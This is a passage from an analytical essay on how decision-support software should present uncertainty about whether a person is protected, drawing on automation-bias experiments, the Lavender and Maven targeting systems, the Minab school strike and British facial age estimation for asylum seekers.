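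These results support keeping some information always visible and putting the rest behind a click, though none of these studies tested this for protected status. The screen should always show the chance that the person is protected and any warning that the case is unlike the calibration data. Call records, earlier photographs and the list of sources can be hidden until the user clicks. Any detail that could change the decision if the user didn't see it, such as a ten-year-old date on the label "barracks", should also always be visible.

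### Which status to name

"75% enemy" and "one in four such people is a civilian" may describe the same man, but they differ in format (percentage or frequency), in the category they name (enemy or civilian), and in whether they describe an individual or a group. They are equivalent only if everyone who is not an enemy is a civilian. That was not the case in Gardony's virtual street, where the remaining 25% would have been the chance that the person was a friendly soldier.

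Two arguments support naming the protected status when stating a probability, and neither depends on a claim about psychology. First, the decision threshold applies to the chance that someone is protected. If that threshold is 5%, an officer can compare it directly with "6% chance of being a child", while "94% adult" requires a subtraction and sounds close to certainty. Second, under the presumption of protection, the legal question is whether enough doubt remains for the person to keep a status they already have.

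Whether the wording would change decisions is less clear. Gardony's bar and dots filled up towards "enemy", which may have caused the loss of caution, but the experiment had no version that filled up towards "friendly". *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports that giving the same number different names, such as a technical quality score or "AI confidence", made almost no difference to people's accuracy or over-reliance. This suggests that labels matter little when they describe the same quantity, but none of the names switched the number from the chance of one status to the chance of the other.

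When doubt is expressed in words, naming the protected status could weaken protection. On the directive's scale, "likely a fighter" and "unlikely to be a civilian" mean the same for a man who must be one or the other. But in the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, the average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, rather than 100%. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, for example, they take "unlikely" to mean 15%. "Likely a fighter" then leaves a 30% chance that the man is a civilian, while "unlikely to be a civilian" leaves a 15% chance. The averages come from people interpreting words, not deciding whether to attack. Still, a designer who wants to lead with civilian status should use a number.

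Making users more careful is a poor reason to name the protected status if the threshold already reflects how bad wrongful exclusion is, because the wording would apply the same caution twice. Officers at a port may also stop noticing the wording if every screen mentions a chance that the person is a child. A fairer wording gives both possibilities in one sentence, with the protected status first: "Of 100 people with this evidence, about 25 are civilians and 75 are fighters."

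An experiment could separate the effects by giving trained analysts the same cases in four versions: "75% fighter", "25% civilian", "three in four such men are fighters" and "one in four such men is a civilian". Researchers should count wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions separately, because a wording that reduces attacks on civilians by making analysts reject every target would otherwise look like a success. The cases should include men on both sides of the decision threshold, because a good format would lead analysts to spare more of those above it without sparing more of those below it.

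## How people act on advice they are told is uncertain

Advice can help an analyst tell civilians from fighters, or it can make the analyst readier to call anyone a fighter. Psychologists measure these two effects separately using signal detection theory, a method for studying judgements made on unclear evidence. The ability to tell cases apart is called sensitivity, and the readiness to give one answer rather than the other is called response bias.

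### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose an analyst judges 100 fighters and 100 civilians, first alone and then with a new display:

| | Alone | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters called fighters | 80 | 90 |
| Civilians called fighters | 20 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.4 |

The last two rows come from the hit rate H, which is the share of fighters called fighters, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of civilians called fighters:

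d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If the analyst calls fighters and civilians "fighter" equally often, d′ is 0. A negative c means that the analyst leans towards "fighter".

The display leaves accuracy unchanged and slightly improves sensitivity, but the analyst wrongly excludes 50% more civilians. If wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the total loss rises from 200 units to 280. A shift towards "fighter" would help only an analyst who had been too cautious.

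Accuracy can be even more misleading when one status is much more common. If 85% of the people who take an age test are adults, an official who classifies everyone as an adult is right 85% of the time but protects none of the children.

People rely on advice appropriately when they follow it as far as its accuracy justifies. They fail to do so when they follow a system's advice even though it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it even though it is right (algorithm aversion). When people trust a system less overall, automation bias falls but algorithm aversion rises, because they reject more of the good advice along with the bad. To reduce both, they have to get better at recognising which advice is wrong.

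### Reading "unknown" as "enemy"

In a study for Canada's defence research agency, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested one of the devices that can report only "friend" or "unknown". In a modified computer game, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint after being told that enemies planned to attack an orphanage. They had to shoot enemies and spare friends, telling them apart by uniform, weapon and movement.

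In one condition, the rifle carried a small box. When a player aimed at someone and pressed a key, a blue light came on if that person was a friend and stayed off otherwise. In another condition, players could call up a handheld map that showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot. Players shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and neither aid was clearly better.

This success depended on the absence of civilians. Every figure in the game was a friend or an enemy, so players could safely read a dark light as "enemy". Real devices sometimes fail to recognise a friend. If a device recognises nine friends out of ten, then among 10 friends and 10 enemies its light stays dark for 11 people, of whom 10 (91%) are enemies. With 80 civilians added, it stays dark for 91 people, of whom 10 (11%) are enemies. Since 10% of the whole group are enemies, a dark light is then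 almost no help in identifying them.

Bryant and Smith note that a person who triggers no reply may be an enemy, a neutral party or a friend whose transponder is broken. But their game rewarded players for ignoring the last two possibilities. An army that trained soldiers on it could teach them to treat anyone who triggers no reply as an enemy, which would be deadly in a village.

### Does reliability change how people use an aid?

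People may not adjust to an aid's quality by themselves, which gives designers more reason to describe it. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whatever the aid's reliability, overreliance (27%) was more common than underreliance (13%).

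Experienced users may not adjust their trust much to match an aid's accuracy. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 drone operators a target-detection aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The operators had to check every alert, so they could see the aid's mistakes, but the two groups did not differ in trust as the researchers had expected. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

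People's reported trust may also be a poor guide to what they do. A 2026 report from USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators' answers to questions about trust were not enough to predict their use of automation. The aviators complied with the automation more when their workload was higher. An agency that tests a warning by asking officers whether they trust the software could therefore miss how the warning affects their decisions.

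A less reliable aid can still do harm, and it may affect some kinds of error more than others. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes a live-fire test in which 12 military police wore goggles that dimmed their vision and used a rifle with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The system's reliability affected how many friendly targets they shot but made no clear difference to how many enemy targets they missed.

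Telling people how reliable a system is seems to help. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated friend-or-unknown device whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those people adjusted their response bias to the changes in reliability more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability for themselves.

Hollands later described a result that is harder to interpret. In an email quoted in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, he wrote that in tests of a system that automatically detects possible targets, people who knew about the system's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. People also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whatever its bias. Motherboard presents this as evidence that information about the system helped soldiers. But if a detector marks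 too many people as targets, a user who knows this should discount its marks, because leaning the same way will lead the user to shoot more people by mistake.

### A warning that the map was ten seconds old

In their other experiment with the handheld map, Bryant and Smith compared people's decisions with and without a warning. Another 24 volunteers played four rounds. The map was up to date in the first and last rounds. In the second and third, it showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier, and the researchers told players about the delay only before the third.

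Players shot more than 90% of enemies in every round. They shot many more friends when the map was delayed, and the warning made no detectable difference.

Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a friend could appear where the map showed no blue dot. A player who read the empty space as "not a friend" would shoot, making the same inference as someone who reads "unknown" as "enemy". Players had been warned that the positions were old, but while deciding whether to fire they still had to work out how far each soldier might have moved. A circle around each dot, with a radius equal to the distance a person could have walked, would have shown them. The experiment did not test this remedy, which is based on the likely cause of the error.

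The order of the rounds weakens the result. Everyone had played with the delayed map before being told about the delay, so some may have noticed it themselves, and others may have formed habits that a warning could not quickly change. The researchers also found no significant fall in sensitivity, although the formula for d′ gives a lower value when false alarms rise and hits stay the same. Their experiment was probably too small to detect the fall.

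A friend can also look like an enemy, or an enemy like a friend, when no device is at fault. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) used an earlier version of the game. In most rounds, they gave two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies a feature of the other side, such as its uniform or rifle. Players shot between 15% and 25% of friends in every round. Neither this share nor their sensitivity (how well they told friends from enemies) changed clearly, but their response bias (how readily they shot) did.

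The report interprets this as a change in caution, with players readier to shoot when some enemies looked friendly and more reluctant when some friends looked hostile. Its results suggest the reverse. A positive c means reluctance to shoot under the report's formula, but the text treats it as readiness. Players also hit fewer enemies in the rounds where some enemies wore the friendly uniform. A simpler explanation is that players judged misleading figures by their appearance and so spared some disguised enemies. Response bias can therefore change because a few cases are deceptive, even if players are no more or less cautious in general.

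### Random advice from a robot that called itself fallible

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice that contained no information. They told 135 participants, mostly students, that they were directing an armed drone over 12 sites. At each site, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. Four had a tick for "enemy" and four a tilde for "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the missing symbol.

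After answering, participants rated their confidence. A human-like robot, either in the room or projected onto a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them. It had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It disagreed in half of the trials, regardless of the right answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy was 54%, compared with about 72% if they had ignored the robot. Participants who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with (49 out of 100 on average) than those who did not (66). They were also more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake. But most of their first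 answers were right, and the reversals introduced more errors than they corrected.

A larger online experiment with 423 Americans gave similar results. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The machine's resemblance to a person made little difference. Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the talking robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain device that gave its verdict in a text box.

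Following the robot was less foolish than it looks. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and an adviser is right a share r of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right. If both answers are equally common, the odds that it is the person are

0.72 × (1 − r) to 0.28 × r

These odds are 1 to 1 when r is 0.72. The person should therefore switch if the adviser is more accurate than they are, and otherwise keep their own answer. An adviser who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 50% of the time can both truthfully say "I can make mistakes", so the statement does not help the person decide whether to switch.

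Participants in the online experiment rated the machine's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If those ratings had been correct, switching to the machine's answer would usually have been sensible. They never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the machine's answers were guesses.

In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse a judgment of "ally" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm someone than by bad advice to refrain. Even if they are right, many civilians can still die because people follow bad advice to harm, if the system makes enough recommendations.

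Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to feel serious, but they acknowledge that it does not resemble real targeting. It tested memory for a symbol that had disappeared. An analyst who doubts a rating can often replay the video or look for another source, and an experienced one may know which kinds of picture the software handles badly. The experiments are better evidence about someone who is unsure and has nothing to check, such as the officer at the port who has only the girl's face to judge by.

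### West Point cadets and the promise of testing

Participants in another experiment could check the evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to say whether each aircraft they saw belonged to their own country or an adversary. The cadets had a guide to wing and tail shapes and saw each aircraft for seven or ten seconds. They answered, received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

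The study sometimes described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and sometimes as still being tested and trained. It called these descriptions high and low confidence, although neither gave a probability that the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of high-confidence trials and 4.6% of low-confidence ones. In a comparison group of 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an AI system or a human made little difference to either group.

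Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" system was no more accurate than the rest, and the cadets were responding only to the claim that it had been tested. Trusting such claims is sensible when testers are honest and their tests resemble the cases at hand. A supplier could exploit that trust by describing its software as "extensively tested" when the tests used clear photographs and the port's camera takes dark ones.

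The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

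It is less clear that military education caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used a chatbot between those dates. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has more reason to follow an adviser. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but neither those scores nor knowledge of AI clearly predicted who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as motivation or habits of checking.

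The published switching rates are also inconsistent. The summary tables give overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice those in the text. The public switched more often than cadets in both, but the exact rates are uncertain.

### Rejecting advice that was right

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to count everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, which would include people who already agreed with it. If 45% were the true rejection rate, algorithm aversion would be far more common than automation bias.

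We can estimate the size of this problem for the cadets. They had 516 easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them (258). The researchers count 229 rejections. If the cadets' first answers were right in 70% of those 258 trials, about 180 of the rejections would have come from people who agreed with the advice from the start, and only about 50 would be real. That could still be a large share of the cadets who received a correction, but it is not 45% of all trials.

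Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. One incident cannot show how often crews do this, but it does show that teaching people to distrust software will not always protect civilians, because sometimes only the software has identified them.

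People can also make mistakes when a system gives no advice. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a user acts on wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because no alert appeared. Their experiment could test only commission. For protected status, omission may be just as dangerous. If software marks hospitals on a map so that pilots can avoid them, a pilot may assume that someone has confirmed an unmarked building is not a hospital. None of these experiments measured how often people make that mistake when they know the list of hospitals is incomplete.

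### Why a warning may fail where a description works

The robot experiments do not show whether the robot's general warning had any effect. Every participant heard the warning, so nobody knows how often people would have followed a robot that had not given one. Participants reversed 58% of their answers, but without the warning they might have reversed 80%. Kahn and colleagues could measure the effect of the description of testing given to the cadets because they varied it from trial to trial.

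That variation may explain part of the effect. A cadet who had just read "extensive testing" could see that "still undergoing testing" was worse. The robot's warning was the same throughout, so it gave participants no reason to trust one piece of advice less than another. But the public also saw both descriptions and hardly responded, so a visible contrast is not always enough. Having an alternative to the advice may also matter. Cadets who doubted the advice could usually compare the aircraft with the guide, and they were good at it, unlike many members of the public. In the robot experiments, nobody could see the symbol again.

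The warning about the ten-second delay fits this explanation. It was true and specific, but it did not show which blank spaces on the map might contain a friend, and it gave players no quick way to find out. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people learned how reliable the device was, which told them how far to trust an "unknown". These results suggest that a warning is more useful when it shows which answers to doubt and the user can do something about them. For the girl on the coast, that favours "this photograph is too dark, take another" over "age estimates may be inaccurate". An experiment would have to vary the two features separately to confirm the pattern.

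### Judging first, feedback and training

A common proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the advice. Participants in both the robot and the aircraft experiments did so, and many still abandoned correct answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so judging first may have helped somewhat, but it does not solve the problem. But if officers write down "child" or "adult" before the software's estimate appears, their agency can count how often they change their answer and, where the person's age is later established, how often the change was right.

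Making people think harder may do more. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which steps that forced people to reflect reduced their over-reliance on AI. They suggest imposing a pause before the advice appears or showing it only on request. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Verification requires a separate source, however, so an officer who only looks longer at the photograph the software analysed has not verified its output.

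Feedback could correct people's mistaken belief that a random robot is more capable than they are, but only over many cases. Even after 20 cases, an adviser that is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of appearing at least 80% accurate. Border officers may wait months to learn someone's age, if they ever do, and analysts may never learn whether a man was a civilian. Practice on old cases with known answers would be quicker, provided the old cases resemble the new ones.

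Feedback from a very good system can also teach people to stop checking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias among people whose decision aid was consistently accurate than among those whose aid varied in accuracy. Trainers could counter this by slipping in cases where the software is wrong. They should also include cases where it correctly identifies someone as protected and the trainee is inclined to disagree, or trainees may learn to reject all its output.

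The cadets' results give some reason for optimism about training, but they don't come from a randomized trial comparing trained and untrained people. Such a trial would be easy to run on new border officers. It should measure the two errors separately and repeat the test after several months, because officers may follow the software more as they grow used to it.

### Confidence for each case

Users need to know whether software is better than they are in the case at hand, but an overall accuracy figure only shows whether it is usually better. Suppose software is right about 95% of clear photographs and 65% of dark ones, while an officer is right about 72% of both. If half the photographs are dark, the software's overall accuracy is 80%, and an officer who knew only that figure would always follow the software. If the officer also knew its accuracy for each kind of photograph, they would follow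 it only on the clear ones and raise their own accuracy from 80% to 83.5%.

The gain depends on people using the information. The earlier experiments with visual puzzles and with soldiers in a virtual street gave little evidence that showing people the system's confidence in each case improves their decisions.

### Treating disagreement as doubt

These remedies all aim to help a person choose between their own judgement and the software's. When wrongful exclusion is much worse than wrongful inclusion, that choice may be unnecessary. Take a group in which 15% are children, with an officer who is right 72% of the time and software that is right 80% of the time, for children and adults alike. If their mistakes are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

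| Officer's judgement | Software's output | Chance that the person is a child |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 64% |
| Adult | Child | 22% |
| Child | Adult | 10% |
| Adult | Adult | 2% |

With a decision threshold of 5%, officials should treat the person as an adult only if the officer and the software both classify them as one. If the two disagree, there is enough doubt to protect the person, whichever is usually more accurate. The British requirement that two officers independently agree works the same way, as would a rule that lets an analyst overrule the software to remove a name from a target list but not to add one.

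Under the rule, officials would treat about 8 children as adults and 360 adults as children in a group of 1,000, compared with 30 and 170 if they simply followed the software. If wrongly excluding a child is 19 times as bad as wrongly including an adult, the rule reduces the total loss from 740 units to 520. It also lowers the share of correct decisions from 80% to 63%, so an agency that judged it by accuracy alone would abandon it.

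The rule also depends on the officer and the software making different mistakes. If the software misjudges half, rather than a fifth, of the children whom the officer takes for adults, the chance that someone is a child when both conclude "adult" rises from 2% to 4%, just below the threshold. This could well happen, since both judge the same tired face. Officers who change their answers to match the software make the problem worse, because their agreement then adds no evidence. The rule should therefore use the judgement that officers record before they see the software's estimate.

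## How doubt is kept or lost between the system and the decision

An officer's first judgement can serve as independent evidence only if later officials can see it and know that it came before the software's estimate. Suppose the officer at the port writes that the girl looks about 17, then sees the estimate of 19 and decides that she is an adult. Her record might develop like this:

| Place | Contents | What has dropped out |
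|---|---|---|
| Software | Estimate of 19, a 40% chance that she is under 18, a warning that the photograph is dark | Nothing yet |
| Officer's screen | 19 | The 40% and the warning |
| Officer's note | "Appears to be an adult. Software agrees." | The officer's first judgement of 17 |
| Housing list | Adult | The estimate and the officer's reasons |
| Asylum file | The officer's note and the housing list | The fact that both rely on the same photograph |

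Somebody has to give the girl a room, so the housing list needs a yes or a no. The asylum file doesn't need one, and a judge who later weighs her account of why she fled would need the 40%, because that is a different decision and may have a different threshold.

The judge may also count one piece of evidence several times. An "over 18" result from a border photograph multiplies the odds that she is an adult by at most 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. If the officer's note and the housing list only repeat that estimate, a judge who treated all three as independent findings would multiply by 1.5 three times and reach 77%. If each entry carried the reference number of the original estimate, the judge could see that all three came from the same source.

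A suspected fighter's record passes from a model to an analyst, then to a target list, and then to an approving officer, who may see only that the man's name is on the list.

### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described such a chain in Gaza. They said that Lavender's scores reflected how closely residents resembled known militants, and that at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. By their account, the army approved general use of its lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about a person's links to militants roughly 90% of the time.

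If this is accurate, the army accepted an error rate of one in ten, which required a judgment about how bad each kind of error is as well as a measurement of the software. By the formula for the decision threshold, approving a whole list on which 10% of the people are civilians makes sense only if killing a civilian is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant, even if bystanders are ignored. The average also hides differences between people on the list. Half of them might have had a 98% chance of being militants and the other half, nearer the cut-off, only 82%.

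The cut-off for counting someone as a Hamas operative reportedly changed. One officer said the number of targets depended on where the army set it, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. *+972 Magazine* did not identify who set the cut-off. A 90% result from a sample taken at one cut-off does not apply to a longer list made with a lower one, so each change required a new sample.

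The officers and the Israeli military disagree about how much review followed. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was male. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in practice. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A log of when analysts opened each file, what they saw and when they approved the target would settle much of the dispute, but nobody has published one.

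### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. American databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website.

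So the label was about ten years out of date, and some people in the American military had reason to doubt it. Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people who prepared the strike never saw the analyst's notes.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained general alerts to re-verify old intelligence. A report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, names two databases that carried such warnings. It adds that staff, under pressure to supply targets, updated records on missile launchers and aircraft first, which posed the most direct threat to US forces, while many lower-priority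 records remained out of date. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

Updating the most dangerous targets first was sensible, but if a target was too unimportant to check, postponing the strike would probably have done little harm. Connecting the databases would have delivered the analyst's remarks, but it would not have stopped a commander from ignoring a warning that was already there.

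The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. The best-supported finding is that the data was out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites an 11 March report that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and public satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings rests on anonymous sources. President Trump first blamed Iran but later told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was responsible.

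In September, UN investigators went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators considered the US forces reckless. A senior American official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

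### What part AI played in Minab

Early reports blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Staff normally choose a fixed site like this one years in advance, and reviewers check it again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares new and old images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer with only the old information had little reason to ask, so a second check of the same record may add almost nothing.

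Bloomberg's sources later described a larger role for software. They said staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the system to flag stale records or contradictions, though officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

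These accounts are compatible. People created the wrong label long before the war and failed to correct it, and software then used the label to recommend a target. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* describes how planners produce target lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with AI tools, and sort them by measures such as distance or the probability of destroying each target. Neither measure depends on whether the label is still correct. A school with a ten-year-old military label can rank near the top because a stationary building is easy to hit.

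The role of language models is less clear. The technology site The Decoder states that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. No public evidence shows that a language model first classified the school as a military site.

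No one outside the investigation can tell whether the Minab strike would have happened without Maven. Human reviewers had missed the wrong label for years. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources say that this pace left less time for confirmation. At a slower pace, planners might have left a low-priority site for later and checked it. Lawfare, a national-security law site, argues that AI can magnify old sources of error as well as create new ones, and the strike fits the first case well.

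### Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether targeting software makes such mistakes more or less common. In November 2026, Shabibi published a study for Airwars of the period after the US military brought Maven's image-recognition models to Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so the study could not directly compare them with other strikes. Instead, it examined how civilian harm changed once Maven was in the country, and found that harm rose. The co-published version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

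That conclusion is justified, but it is weaker than the headline may suggest, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, for example, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. A rise in deaths after December could come from the new rules, more strikes, fighters moving into towns, better reporting of deaths, or Maven.

Dividing deaths by strikes would help only partly. Suppose 10 strikes kill five civilians in the year before a system arrives, and 40 strikes kill 12 in the year after. Deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.3, although more than twice as many civilians die. If the system made each strike more accurate and also let the army carry out more of them, both figures matter, and people on the ground experience the total number of deaths. If the army would have carried out the extra strikes anyway, the system may have saved lives.

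The Pentagon could learn much more from its own records by comparing strikes made with and without Maven's help in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. But if commanders used Maven mainly in difficult cases, this comparison would make it look worse than it was. A stronger test would compare units that received Maven at different times for reasons unrelated to the fighting, such as a delayed delivery.

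### Age estimates at the British border

Britain has not yet introduced the software, so there is still time to measure its effect first. According to EIN's *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*, the Home Office signed a three-year contract worth £322,000 in May 2026. It expects to try the technology on live asylum cases in Dover in 2027, then introduce it more widely around the middle of that year.

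Officers already make many mistakes without facial age estimation. Winson's *Home Office unveils plans to implement Facial Age Estimation technology at border* reports that officials assessed more than 6,400 people who claimed to be children in the year to March 2026, and that 43% were "found to be adults". But an adult classification is not always final. EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* cites Home Office statistics showing that officials initially classed at least 326 children as adults between July and December 2025.

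That figure fits POST's 17% if officials initially classed about 1,900 people as adults in those six months. Biometric Update repeats the 17% but describes it as the share "incorrectly identified as children", so a figure for children wrongly classed as adults became one for adults wrongly classed as children.

The Home Office and its critics expect different things from the tool. The Home Office says a wider range of information will let officers decide "with greater confidence" and so help vulnerable children get support. A representative of Humans for Rights Network, which supports asylum seekers, says the Home Office wants the estimates to back up decisions that wrongly treat children as adults. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, fears automation bias and wants the estimate to remain advisory.

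Making officers more confident would be an improvement only if they were also right more often. The minister responsible, Alex Norris, presents the tool as a way to stop adults who falsely claim to be children. Jo Schofield of the British Association of Social Workers objects that this turns a duty to protect children into a "hunt" for adults. An officer who has heard mainly about false claims may notice an estimate of 19 more readily than one of 17.

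The ministry also disbanded its scientific committee on age estimation, which could have examined these questions, shortly before ministers announced the plans. Tim Cole, a former member, suspects that it did so because the committee would have been "quite damning" about the technology. Cole says the ministry's stated reason was that the members' expertise was too specialised and not relevant to faces. Whatever the motive, the ministry lost a source of independent scrutiny.

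### Safeguards with some evidence

The 326 children would still be classed as adults if nobody had reassessed them. To estimate how many mistakes remain, the Home Office could use the kind of random audit suggested earlier for armies, by sending a random sample of people classed as adults for a full assessment whether or not anyone had complained.

Correcting an error after a strike is too late for the victims but can protect others whose records contain the same kind of error. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered its usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike. US Central Command, which ran the war, had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. An American official said that a separate investigation had replaced the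 usual review, and that the investigation's findings needed further examination because the failures went back years. Even so, the military could have issued a warning to check other old records before deciding who was to blame.

The evidence for an independent second judgement is mixed. Two people who make different mistakes can catch each other's errors, as the earlier calculation with the officer and the software showed. Local authorities overturn many of the border officers' decisions, and their social workers do more than repeat the first look because they have more time and can ask about school and family. In Minab, by contrast, several checks apparently relied on one outdated label. For a target, independence should mean at least a new image or a different source, found by someone who has not seen the recommendation.

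A team that looks specifically for signs of civilian use could provide this. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. At an hour per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need almost six months. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program* reports that the defence secretary made the cuts against commanders' advice and that the department is considering a partial reversal. A bigger team could have found the school's website, though it might still have missed the school.

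Since the strike, Palantir has added features that search the underlying intelligence for contradictions and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many anomalies they miss. Users who wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records before the strike now have more reason to expect it, and may treat the absence of a flag as clearance. The screen should therefore list the checks the software completed and those it could not.

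### Safeguards that remain proposals

An expiry date would remove a target from the list until somebody verified it again. The Minab databases had something weaker, a warning that commanders could bypass. How long a label should last depends on how often similar buildings change use. Suppose 2% do each year, analysts are 98% sure of a label when they enter it, and the army requires 95% certainty. The label should then expire after about 18 months. If only 0.5% change use each year, it could last about six years. Under either rule, the Minab label would have expired before the war unless someone had renewed it. Renewal has to require new evidence, since an analyst in a hurry could otherwise just change the date.

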